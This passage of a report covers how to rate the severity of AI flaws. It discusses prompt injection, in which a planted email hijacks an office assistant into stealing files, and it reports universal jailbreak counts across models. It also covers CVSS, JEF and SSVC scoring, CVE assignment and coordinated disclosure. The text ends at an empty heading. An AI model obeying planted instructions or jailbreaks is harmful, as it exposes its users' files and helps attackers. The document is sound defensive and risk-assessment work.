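AI nearly triples the harm in this example, although it improves only one of the three steps and doesn't make any single attack more damaging. Most of the increase comes from more frequent attacks and a better chance of getting in. SaferAI also found that AI helps attackers in different ways in different models, which a single threshold for "cyber capability" would hide.

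A developer could use such a model to rate a jailbreak by the harm it would restore. Suppose the developer's safeguards prevent 90% of the additional $94 million in annual harm. A jailbreak that defeated them completely, and that every group learned about, would restore about $85 million of harm a year. This score would rise smoothly with the AI model's capability and would be lower if the safeguards had been preventing little harm.

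These totals are very uncertain. If each of the four main quantities with AI could plausibly be half or double its estimate, these are 90% ranges, and the errors are independent and symmetrical in proportional terms, then the 90% range for the total runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate, or $36 million to $576 million. That range includes the figure without AI. Errors that affect both columns equally, such as a wrong figure for the harm per success, cancel out in the ratio between them, which is therefore more reliable than either total. A rater could use these models to compare two bypasses but shouldn't quote the dollar figures as forecasts.

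Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how well a model could carry out real attacks. A hacking exercise has a known solution and no defenders who might notice the intruder, so experts have to guess how much of the skill carries over. Benchmarks can also become too easy or end up in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recent flaws because the model might have seen the old ones in training.

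SaferAI's risk models cover attackers who deliberately use AI. Extending them to hijacked agents would require adding the number of exposed agents, what those agents can reach, how often they follow the attacker's instructions, and how often they complete the attacker's task.

### Imprecise thresholds, set by the companies

Two careful assessors could interpret many of the words in the thresholds differently, such as "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical and "sufficient" help in Google's. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". It judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below an earlier version of that threshold, but found that ruling out that the model had reached it was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

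Developers can reasonably defend vague thresholds, because a precise test score would quickly become outdated and a model could pass or fail it for reasons unrelated to real attacks. In 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. A vague threshold can also work if the developer acts as soon as it can't rule out that a model has crossed it. OpenAI did this when it tightened its monitoring of Astra more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical.

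The companies' control over the whole process is harder to defend. The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI sets the scale, defines the "Critical" threshold on it, and does the assessing. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April revision, similarly criticizes Google for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Companies can change the consequences of crossing a threshold as well as the threshold itself. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy makes such delays depend largely on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic may be right about overall risk, but under the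 new policy, crossing a threshold no longer has a guaranteed consequence.

The Astra case supports both sides. OpenAI put its own model in the most restrictive category and delayed parts of its development and release. A company that only wanted favourable ratings would have avoided this. The Michael Dukakis Institute acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount, including facts against its own interest. But the framework called for a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI also judged what was adequate. It released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after first suspecting that it was Critical.

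Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This adds some outside pressure, but the sum is small for these companies, and the law doesn't stop them from writing a weaker framework. Outside review of the evidence would do more. Anthropic promises such review for risk reports on its most capable models if the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

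### Harm that adds up below the threshold

Thresholds for rare disasters can miss a large number of small losses. In the first worked example of the office assistant, the weaker model had an expected loss of $3,000 per planted email, and no theft cost more than $50,000. If attackers sent a million such emails a year to companies using similar assistants, the expected loss would be $3 billion, but no theft would come near SB 53's minimum of $1 billion in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Reaching even $200 billion would take about 67 million planted emails.

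Developers can reply that the frameworks deliberately focus on harms that nobody could correct in time. OpenAI tracks a risk only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Companies have a chance to notice a wave of small thefts and restrict their assistants' permissions to limit further damage, but they may not get that chance with an attack that disables a national power grid. OpenAI also says its other safety measures address many harms below this level.

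This is a good reason to keep thresholds high, but only if something else accounts for the smaller losses. CVSS doesn't account for their total, because it doesn't measure how many customers a flaw affects. A flaw in a popular model can therefore cause billions of dollars in losses while staying below every threshold.

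## Rating one flaw that affects many models

A CVSS score describes one flaw in one product, but the planted email that hijacks the office assistant may also hijack a rival company's assistant, a coding tool and a customer service agent. Whoever rates the flaw then has to decide whether it is one flaw or several, whether a single rating can cover every case, and whether the number of affected models should raise the rating. The models may also differ widely in capability, so the same attack can do far more harm through one than another.

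### Why models share flaws

Prompt injection is the clearest example of a shared flaw, because no current language model reliably separates instructions from data. Developers also train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse harmful requests, which probably leaves the models with similar weaknesses.

An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one it was written for. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that transferred with almost no change in wording. One affected eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven.

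Attacks transfer more easily from well-defended models to poorly defended ones than the reverse, as the replayed attacks from Gray Swan's hijacking competition showed. If an attack works against a well-defended model, a rater should assume that less well-defended models are vulnerable until someone tests them. Success against a poorly defended model is much weaker evidence that other models are vulnerable.

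### A shared technique, component or design

Products can have a flaw in common for different reasons, and the reason determines who can fix it.

| What the products share | Example | Who has to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A technique that works on several models | The two jailbreaks in the CERT note | Each model's developer |
| A component, such as one model inside many products | A planted email that hijacks every assistant running on the same model | The model's developer, though each product's vendor can limit the harm |
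| A design that several vendors chose independently | Coding tools that let a model use powerful features unchecked | Each product's vendor |

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI flaws, uses Claude as an example of a shared component. People use Claude through Anthropic's website and programming interface, and inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. If Anthropic trains the hosted model to resist an attack, all of these products can benefit at once.

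Coding tools are a good example of a shared design. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that a researcher named Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in them, and that several attacks worked on every tool tested. Marzouk said the vendors had treated the features of the underlying code editors as safe because they had been there for years, and had not reconsidered them after adding agents that can act on their own. Changing the model would not have corrected that mistake. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes a similar case from August, in which researchers found critical flaws in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations for their own agents, but other organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

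A rater can often tell whether a flaw comes from the product or the model by changing one part at a time. If an attack still works after the vendor switches the product to another developer's model, the product's design is probably at fault. If it works in several products but only while they run on one particular model, the model is the more likely cause. However, products that run on the same model don't necessarily share a flaw. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks in other software on the same models, most of them failed.

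### One pool of attacks, four models

A technique that affects many models may affect some far more than others. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested this for the non-profit FAR.AI in July by running the same 1,500 jailbreaks on four leading models. They made 1,000 of the jailbreaks by randomly combining techniques from a mostly public pool, and an experienced tester chose the other 500 combinations. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

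| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

A single severity score for this pool of techniques would be badly wrong for at least two of the four models. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to defences, not capability. The two models that resisted the techniques come from developers who had spent more than a year building several layers of safeguards.

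Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every area, while others helped on only one model or in only one area. A newer version of a model wasn't always safer. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological jailbreaks that had been universal on Grok 4.3, but it was vulnerable to at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports a similar spread across 15 models. Attacks made in a single message succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 7.89% to 88.30%. Success rates rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but fell for three Amazon models. Turning on Grok's reasoning was associated with a drop of nearly 45 points in longer conversations. One model can therefore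 need two ratings, depending on a setting that customers of a product built on it may never see.

In the FAR.AI study, Timm and colleagues tested chat models without tools, so their results cover jailbreaks but not the hijacking of agents. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can work better against strong defences. Their automatic judge missed about 24% of the attacks that people judged successful, although this doesn't seem to have changed the ranking. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not how much harm it does.

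A rater can treat a zero on the leaderboard as a sign of good defences, but not as grounds for listing a model as unaffected. If one combination in 10,000 worked on Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none that worked. But the toolkit can build more than 100 million combinations, so over 10,000 of them would still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

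### Four ways to rate a shared flaw

Someone who rates a shared flaw could publish one worst-case score, a separate score for each combination of model and product, a range of scores, or a score that rises with the number of models affected.

CVSS has guidance for a similar problem. Programmers build products from libraries of ready-made code, and a flaw in one library can affect thousands of products. The person rating the flaw can't know how all of them use the library, so FIRST tells raters to score it for a reasonable worst case and, where possible, to publish their assumptions. Anyone rating a product that contains the library then has to rescore the flaw for that product.

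FIRST's example is a library that converts images. The rater should assume that some program accepts images from strangers over the internet and passes them to the library unchecked, possibly while running with high privileges. A product that only converts files already on the user's computer would get a lower score. If a product never uses the faulty part of the library, its score is 0.

A model inside a product is much like a software library, because its developer doesn't know whether a customer will connect it to a payroll system or use it to suggest recipes. A flaw exploited through planted emails could score 0 in an assistant that reads only what its own user types, even if the same model is easy to hijack in other products.

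The worst case is less useful for a model than for an image library, though, because a general-purpose model can run almost anything. A developer could reasonably assume an agent that reads messages from strangers, runs code with administrator privileges and never waits for human approval. An easy hijack of that agent could score 10.0 in CVSS. If the developer made the same assumption every time, most of its hijacking flaws would score 10.0 or close to it, and the scores wouldn't help it decide which to fix first. Publishing the assumptions matters more here than the score, because a customer whose agent can't run code can immediately see that the score is too high for its setup.

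FIRST also allows several base scores for one flaw when versions or platforms differ, as long as the rater publishes each score's metric values and says which products it covers. Its example is an attack that is easy on an old operating system but harder on a new one with built-in protection. A model trained to resist injection closely resembles the newer system, although the guidance doesn't mention AI models. If several scores apply but the rater gives only one, it must be the highest.

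Separate scores are the most accurate, but twenty models in fifty products would need up to 1,000 of them, and many would change whenever a developer updated a model. A range takes less work and shows how much the score varies. If a flaw scores between 8.2 and 8.4 everywhere, nobody needs to score it again for each product. If the range is 2 to 9, customers can see that the severity depends heavily on their own set-up. But they can't tell from the range which end applies to them, and software that sorts flaws by score usually needs a single number.

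### When the score rises with the number of models

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, counts the affected models in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. The score runs from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × retargetability + 0.3 × fidelity)

Each term is a share between 0 and 1. The first two are the shares of tested vendors and tested models that the jailbreak affects, and 0DIN caps the counts at 5 vendors and 31 models. Retargetability is the share of forbidden subjects on which the jailbreak works. Fidelity is the average quality of the output, including its detail and correctness. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. The four terms contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points, for a total score of 6.95.

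Breadth accounts for up to 4 of the 10 points, and no term measures how capable the affected models are. Fidelity comes closest, because a better model may give more accurate answers, but 0DIN's standard tests check for particular content. One measures how much of a passage from the first Harry Potter book the model reproduces, and a model that recites it perfectly gets full marks whether or not it can do harder tasks.

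One objection to scoring breadth is that breaking ten weak models may matter less than breaking one strong one. Suppose one jailbreak affects ten weak models from four vendors, another affects only the most capable model on the market, and 0DIN tests both on 31 models from 5 vendors. The first gets about 2.5 points for breadth and the second about 0.5. If both work on the same subjects, the second can match the first's total score only if its fidelity is about 65 percentage points higher.

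0DIN partly anticipates this. A jailbreak qualifies only if it affects at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Command R, which 0DIN considers too prone to breaking their own rules. Once a jailbreak qualifies, though, these models count as much as any other. The score also depends on which models the tester includes. If a jailbreak affects 5 of 10 models, adding ten easy targets to the test would make that 15 of 20 and raise the score by almost 0.4.

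Whether the objection succeeds depends on who chooses the model. With a jailbreak, the attacker chooses, so the most capable affected model largely determines the harm. Someone who can get a crude phishing kit from one weak model gains very little from getting it from nine others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the related point that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several more, so overall security depends greatly on the weakest safeguards within reach. The number of affected models still matters for the repair, because one developer's fix achieves little while an equally capable model remains vulnerable.

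Victims of a prompt injection have chosen the model they use, so an attack that works on more models exposes more victims. In the first worked example of the office assistant, the expected loss per planted email was $3,000 with the weaker model and $9,000 with the stronger one. If each model runs in 10,000 assistants and an attacker sends one email to each assistant, an attack that works on ten weak models has an expected loss of $300 million, while one that works only on one strong model has an expected loss of $90 million. Counting models therefore makes more sense for prompt injections than for jailbreaks, the attacks 0DIN designed its formula to rate.

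The number of affected models is a poor measure of how many products are exposed, because a model that runs in a million assistants adds as much to the score as one that runs in a hundred.

### One flaw in three models and two products

Suppose the planted email works on three models from different developers:

- a weak model that follows ordinary planted emails but can't pick out valuable files;
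- a strong model that also follows them and finds the best files;
- a hardened model that is just as capable as the strong one but follows only emails written specially for it.

The weak, strong and hardened models can each run in the office assistant or in a simpler product that shows the employee a plain-text summary of new mail and can't send anything. In the summariser, an attacker can only distort the summary, for example by adding a false reminder. With the weak or strong model, the CVSS values for how the attack works are the same as in the office assistant, but the only harm is a low loss of integrity in the summariser itself, so the score is 5.3. With the hardened model, attack complexity becomes high and the score falls to 2.3. The office assistant's scores are based on the same judgments as before.

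The JEF formula needs some adapting, because 0DIN wrote it for jailbreaks. Here the four attacker tasks from the operator's test replace the forbidden subjects, and the average completion rate replaces fidelity. The weak model completes 37.5% of the tasks it starts and the other two complete 87.5%, an average of 70.8%. All three vendors and models are affected, and each task succeeds on at least one model:

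10 × (0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.708) = 9.1

| Product and model | One worst-case score | Separate scores | Published range | Score that rises with the number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant, weak model | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.3 to 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Office assistant, strong model | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.3 to 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Office assistant, hardened model | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.3 to 8.4 | 9.1 |
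| Summariser, weak model | 8.4 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Summariser, strong model | 8.4 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Summariser, hardened model | 8.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 to 8.4 | 9.1 |

The JEF score of 9.1 isn't comparable with CVSS scores. Although both scales run from 0 to 10, it doesn't mean more harm than a CVSS score of 8.4. The 9.1 also depends on what the rater counts as the same flaw. If an email written specially for the hardened model counts as a different attack, only two of the three models are affected, the average completion rate becomes 62.5%, and the score drops to 7.5.

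Only the separate scores show where capability matters. Replacing the weak model with the strong one raises the office assistant's score from 7.1 to 8.4 but leaves the summariser's at 5.3, because a better model still can't use permissions the summariser lacks. The single worst-case score also depends on capability, but less visibly. Without the strong model, the worst case would be 7.1, so releasing it would raise the published score for all customers, including those who never install it.

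Readers need different information about the flaw. The operator of the summariser should use the separate score for its own set-up, because the worst-case score would make a minor problem look urgent. A developer that knows nothing about its customers' products has to start from a worst case and state its assumptions. Someone coordinating repairs across the industry needs to know how many vendors are affected, but a list of them is more useful than a score that combines this information with other factors. Following FIRST's approach to libraries, a rater could publish the worst-case score with its assumptions, separate scores for the main products, and a list of affected models.

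### Who gives a shared flaw its identifier

People who rate the same flaw need a shared way to identify it. For ordinary software, they use identifiers from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. The programme authorises several kinds of organisation to assign them, including software vendors, researchers and national response teams, and vendors often assign the identifiers for their own products. OpenAI, for example, has a policy of listing confirmed public CVEs for its products on its website.

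The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product. A general technique for hijacking models doesn't fit this definition, but a flaw that lets the technique work in a particular product can. A separate catalogue lists types of weakness and covers prompt injection under entry CWE-1427. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page shows a flaw in GitLab, the code-hosting software, filed under that entry.

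Assigners decide how many vulnerabilities there are by considering whether each one could be fixed independently. According to Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, which quotes version 4.0 of the rules, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one identifier. Products that only have similar designs normally get separate identifiers, which is why Marzouk's findings have 24. The number of identifiers is therefore a bad measure of a shared flaw's severity. A flaw in a library used by thousands of products might get one identifier, while a few mistakes that many vendors made separately might get 24.

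A shared jailbreak may not get a CVE identifier. Under the CVE rules, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A safety classifier that misses some harmful requests would probably fall under this rule. CVE Board minutes mention a draft guide on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should get identifiers. The working group that drafted it stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models.

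### Who coordinates the fixes

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has notified companies when a flaw in ordinary software affects several of them. Its note on the two jailbreaks shows how the process works with AI vendors. The center notified most of the developers on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, about Grok, on April 8, then published the note on April 25. X had 17 days' notice, compared with 50 for Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI.

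According to the note, various vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but of the seven vendors in its status list, only DeepSeek has a published statement. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The list shows DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the note names it among the affected services. A count of affected vendors can thus depend on what each vendor is willing to call a vulnerability.

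The CERT Coordination Center kept severity separate from breadth. It considered the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" and added that their systemic nature heightened the risk of an attack. A formula such as JEF would have combined the two into one number.

Most reports never reach a coordinator. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn every company has to find the right form for each one and enter much the same information each time.

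Their answer is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released on July 1, 2026. The reporter fills in one form and chooses who should receive it, and the software suggests developers, security agencies and databases based on the systems named in the report. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports can enter the CERT centre's system, where experts review them, contact the affected companies and can issue CVE identifiers. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations were receiving reports through the tool at its launch.

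More detailed reports would also make ratings more accurate. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and the product through which the reporter used the model, but most forms ask only for the model's name. In the invented example, a rater who knew only that the flaw affects "the strong model" could not choose between 5.3 and 8.4. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports also state how often the unwanted output appears. Another developer could then run the same test and see whether its own model is more or less exposed.

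### Reports that stay with one developer

Confidentiality terms can stop a researcher from warning a second developer. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly allow a participant to report the same jailbreak to another affected company. This restriction matters most when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because several companies then need to fix it.

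Developers can reasonably argue for secrecy, because a working jailbreak for weapons questions is dangerous and every additional recipient could leak it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports it sends. These risks justify limiting who learns the details and for how long, but they don't justify withholding them from another company whose model has the same flaw. The independent organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would notify all affected developers at the same time, under an embargo that ends once they have had reasonable time to fix the flaw.

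Some channels are already more open. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly lets researchers report the same finding to other vendors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share such information under an agreement the Forum arranged, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish how much they use it. SpaceXAI is not on the Forum's member list, and it develops Grok, on which FAR.AI found the most universal jailbreaks.

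Under the CVE rules, vendors that assign their own identifiers must offer a way to request one without terms that would prevent its publication, or they lose the right to handle the request first. This requirement doesn't help with a jailbreak that falls outside the CVE definition, or with a company that accepts no reports. According to *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), 39% of the vendors studied either dismissed reports about AI flaws or had no channel for receiving them.

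Secrecy can also leave a shared flaw underrated even when everyone is honest. Suppose a researcher reports the planted email only to the company that sells the summariser with the hardened model. The company correctly rates the flaw 2.3, puts it near the bottom of its list and, because of a confidentiality agreement, tells nobody. The same flaw scores 8.4 in an office assistant that runs on the strong model, but the assistant's operator doesn't know the flaw exists.

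## Turning a rating into a deadline and revising it

A company that rates the planted email at 8.4 still has to decide whether to act tonight or at the next routine update. It also has to decide when to recheck the rating, since the office assistant's model may change several times a year.

### Why severity is a poor guide to urgency

Many security teams fix software flaws in order of their CVSS scores. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes how this makes teams deal with thousands of flaws that pose little real-world risk, and how it may lead them to overlook flaws that attackers are exploiting but that score lower because the attack is complex or requires a login.

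Two invented flaws show how the order can go wrong:

| | CVSS score | Loss if exploited | Chance of exploitation within 30 days | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 9.3 | $500,000 | 0.2% | $1,000 |
| Flaw B | 7.1 | $100,000 | 20% | $20,000 |

A team that went by CVSS would fix flaw A first, although flaw B has 20 times the expected loss.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each flaw with a CVE identifier a probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS can help an organisation cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy needs. But EPSS doesn't account for how important the affected system is to its owner, and it can't score a flaw that has no CVE identifier. If the operator built the office assistant itself, the flaw that the planted email exploits probably has no identifier,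 so the operator has to estimate the likelihood of exploitation from its own mail logs and from reports of similar attacks.

### Deadlines based on risk

In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a different body from CAISI, changed how federal civilian agencies set their deadlines for fixing flaws. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

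- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give the attacker partial or total control of the system?

Resilient Cyber says the directive formally replaces deadlines based on CVSS scores. CISA's text supports this, since none of the four questions uses a CVSS score. The change was less sudden than it sounds, though, because CISA created the catalogue in 2021 and had already told agencies to prioritize the flaws in it, whatever their scores.

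Cybersecurity Dive reported these deadlines for flaws that attackers are exploiting on internet-facing systems:

| | Partial control | Total control |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can automate the exploit | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for signs of compromise |
| Attackers can't automate it | 2 weeks | 3 days, plus a check for signs of compromise |

Agencies have longer if nobody is exploiting the flaw yet or the system isn't exposed to the internet. They must start meeting the new deadlines on December 7, and CISA will consider each year whether to shorten them. In October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that CISA was already setting very short deadlines for flaws that hackers were exploiting. The directive binds only federal agencies, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates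 Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director encouraging others to adopt similar policies.

Suppose an agency applied these deadlines to the office assistant while attackers were exploiting its flaw. If attackers couldn't automate the exploit, a stronger model that turned partial control into total control would shorten the deadline from two weeks to three days. If they could automate it, the agency would have three days with either model.

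Cybersecurity Dive reports that vendors sometimes need more than three days to develop a patch, so an agency might have to disconnect a critical system while it waits. Prompt injection may never have a complete patch, so a deadline for the planted email should apply to something the operator can do, such as restricting who can receive the assistant's mail.

### The office assistant in a decision tree

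The directive's questions about exploitation, automation and control closely match those in Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). This method uses a decision tree instead of a score: the rater answers a few questions, and the answers lead to a priority. CISA (2022) published its own version with four priorities:

| Priority | When to fix the flaw |
|---|---|
| Track | Within the standard update time |
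| Track* | Within the standard update time, with closer monitoring |
| Attend | Sooner than the standard update time, with supervisors involved |
| Act | As soon as possible, with senior leaders involved |

An operator could answer CISA's four questions about the planted email as follows:

1. **Exploitation: public proof of concept.** Nobody has reported an attack on this particular assistant, but prompt injection is a well-known method, which CISA treats like a published demonstration.
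2. **Automatable: yes.** A program can collect addresses, write the emails and send them. With the hardened model, which follows only specially written emails, the answer would probably be no.
3. **Technical impact: partial or total, depending on the model.** The weak model fails at most of what an attacker might ask, so it gives the attacker only limited control. The strong model can finish nearly any task its tools allow, which comes close to total control of the assistant.
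4. **Mission and well-being: medium.** The assistant supports the company's essential work but isn't essential itself, and a theft of files would do little harm to the public.

The model's capability therefore changes the answer to the third question, while its resistance to attack changes the answer to the second.

| | Before anyone attacks this assistant | Once attackers are exploiting the flaw |
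|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Track | Attend |
| Strong model | Track* | Act |
| Hardened model, as capable as the strong one | Track* | Attend |

At first, the strong model warrants only closer monitoring. Once attacks begin, it raises the priority to the highest level. Across CISA's decision tree, raising the technical impact from partial to total changes the priority for 7 of the 18 combinations of other answers. For 3 of those 7, the only change is closer monitoring.

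A rater could dispute the third answer and choose "partial" even for the strong model, because the attacker can't change the assistant's settings. CISA doesn't offer "unknown" as an option, so the rater has to make the most reasonable assumption and should write down why.

In *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) provides a different tree for organisations that run the affected software. It has a question about harm to people and to the organisation's mission but none about technical impact, so a more capable model matters only if it makes that harm worse. For an assistant that anyone can email, a demonstrated flaw that attackers can automate stays at "scheduled" while this harm is low or medium. If the harm is high, the priority becomes "out-of-cycle", which means acting at the next opportunity and working overtime if necessary. If a more capable model only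 made file theft more effective, the priority would probably stay at "scheduled".

Neither tree gives a number of days. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* notes that many organisations already have four levels of response time and can match them to the four priorities.

OWASP is developing a tree of this kind in parallel with AIVSS, to turn severity bands into decisions about what to fix. AIVSS version 0.8 doesn't use SSVC to calculate its score. CERT/CC has a draft with the same four priorities as its tree for operators. The tree would be useful because AIVSS puts so many agent flaws in its top two bands. Two flaws that both score 9.2 could get different priorities if attackers were exploiting only one of them.

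### What developers have promised

AI developers have made few commitments that resemble CISA's deadlines. The clearest is Anthropic's promise in June to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity" for the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and that it would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing.

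The promise gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. The response starts only after the company has confirmed the severity, however long that takes, and a preliminary mitigation may not stop the attack completely. The announcement gives no response times for less severe jailbreaks, and OpenAI's safety framework sets no deadline for closing a bypass.

Developers have some reason to avoid promising a complete fix within days. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic announced an improved classifier 18 days after the export controls took effect, even though it was under heavy pressure and considered the finding minor. But developers could set a separate deadline for a first mitigation, such as temporarily blocking a wider range of requests. If they also published a response time for each severity level, outsiders could check whether they had met it.

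### When to reopen a rating

A rating describes a particular model with particular permissions at a particular time. Any of these events could make it wrong:

| Event | What it can change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or an update to the current one | Follow rate, completion rate and loss | Repeat the attacker tasks |
| More reasoning effort | Mainly the completion rate | Repeat the tasks that the model failed at lower effort |
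| A new tool or permission | The most harm an attacker could do | Recalculate the upper bound |
| A new safeguard | Follow rate or loss, and the completion rate of the remaining attacks | Test attacks written to get past it |
| Better public tools | A jailbreak's capability gain, or what a thief can do with stolen files | Repeat the comparison with current tools |
| The first known attack | Likelihood | Answer the exploitation question again |

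OWASP also recommends reassessing an agent at regular risk reviews and considering how changes interact. Two changes that are minor alone can be serious together. For example, it may add little danger to give a code-running tool to a model too weak to use it well, or to upgrade a model that can only read mail. An operator that tested each change separately could miss what the stronger model can do with the new tool.

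Some of these events are easy to miss. A developer can update a hosted model without the operator doing anything, and an employee may be able to raise the reasoning effort in a menu, which alone changed the results of the robot-arm study. Going back to an older version should also reopen the rating, because CERT/CC warns that this can reintroduce a fixed flaw.

### A worked revision

Suppose an upgrade halves the office assistant's follow rate but triples its completion rate. These figures are invented:

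| | Old model | New model | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow rate | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Completion rate | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| Attack success rate | 6% | 9% | 1.5 |
| Expected loss per attempt if each theft costs $50,000 | $3,000 | $4,500 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss per attempt if the new model's thefts cost $200,000 | $3,000 | $18,000 | 6 |

The developer could truthfully advertise that the new model follows planted instructions half as often, even though attacks on the assistant now succeed 1.5 times as often. The follow rate would have had to fall to a third of its old value, about 6.7%, to cancel out the higher completion rate. If the new model also finds more valuable files, the expected loss is six times as high.

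A small test could miss the rise in the attack success rate. With 100 planted emails per model, the operator would expect 6 successes with the old model and 9 with the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The operator would need about 1,200 emails per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The change in the completion rate is much easier to detect. If the old model finished 6 of the 20 attacks it followed and the new one finished 9 of 10, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 200 tests.

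The operator can now revise the rating, but the CVSS base score stays at 8.4. An operator that had lowered its own score to 7.1 because the old model searched files poorly has to raise it again if the new model finds valuable files. In CISA's tree, the technical impact changes from partial to total, so the priority rises from Track to Track*, or from Attend to Act if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

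The next upgrade may have the opposite effect. The completion rate is already 90%, so it can't triple again. If the follow rate halves to 5% and the completion rate reaches 100%, the attack success rate will fall to 5%, lower than it was with the original model. The operator therefore has to test each upgrade instead of assuming the last trend will continue.

### Three common mistakes

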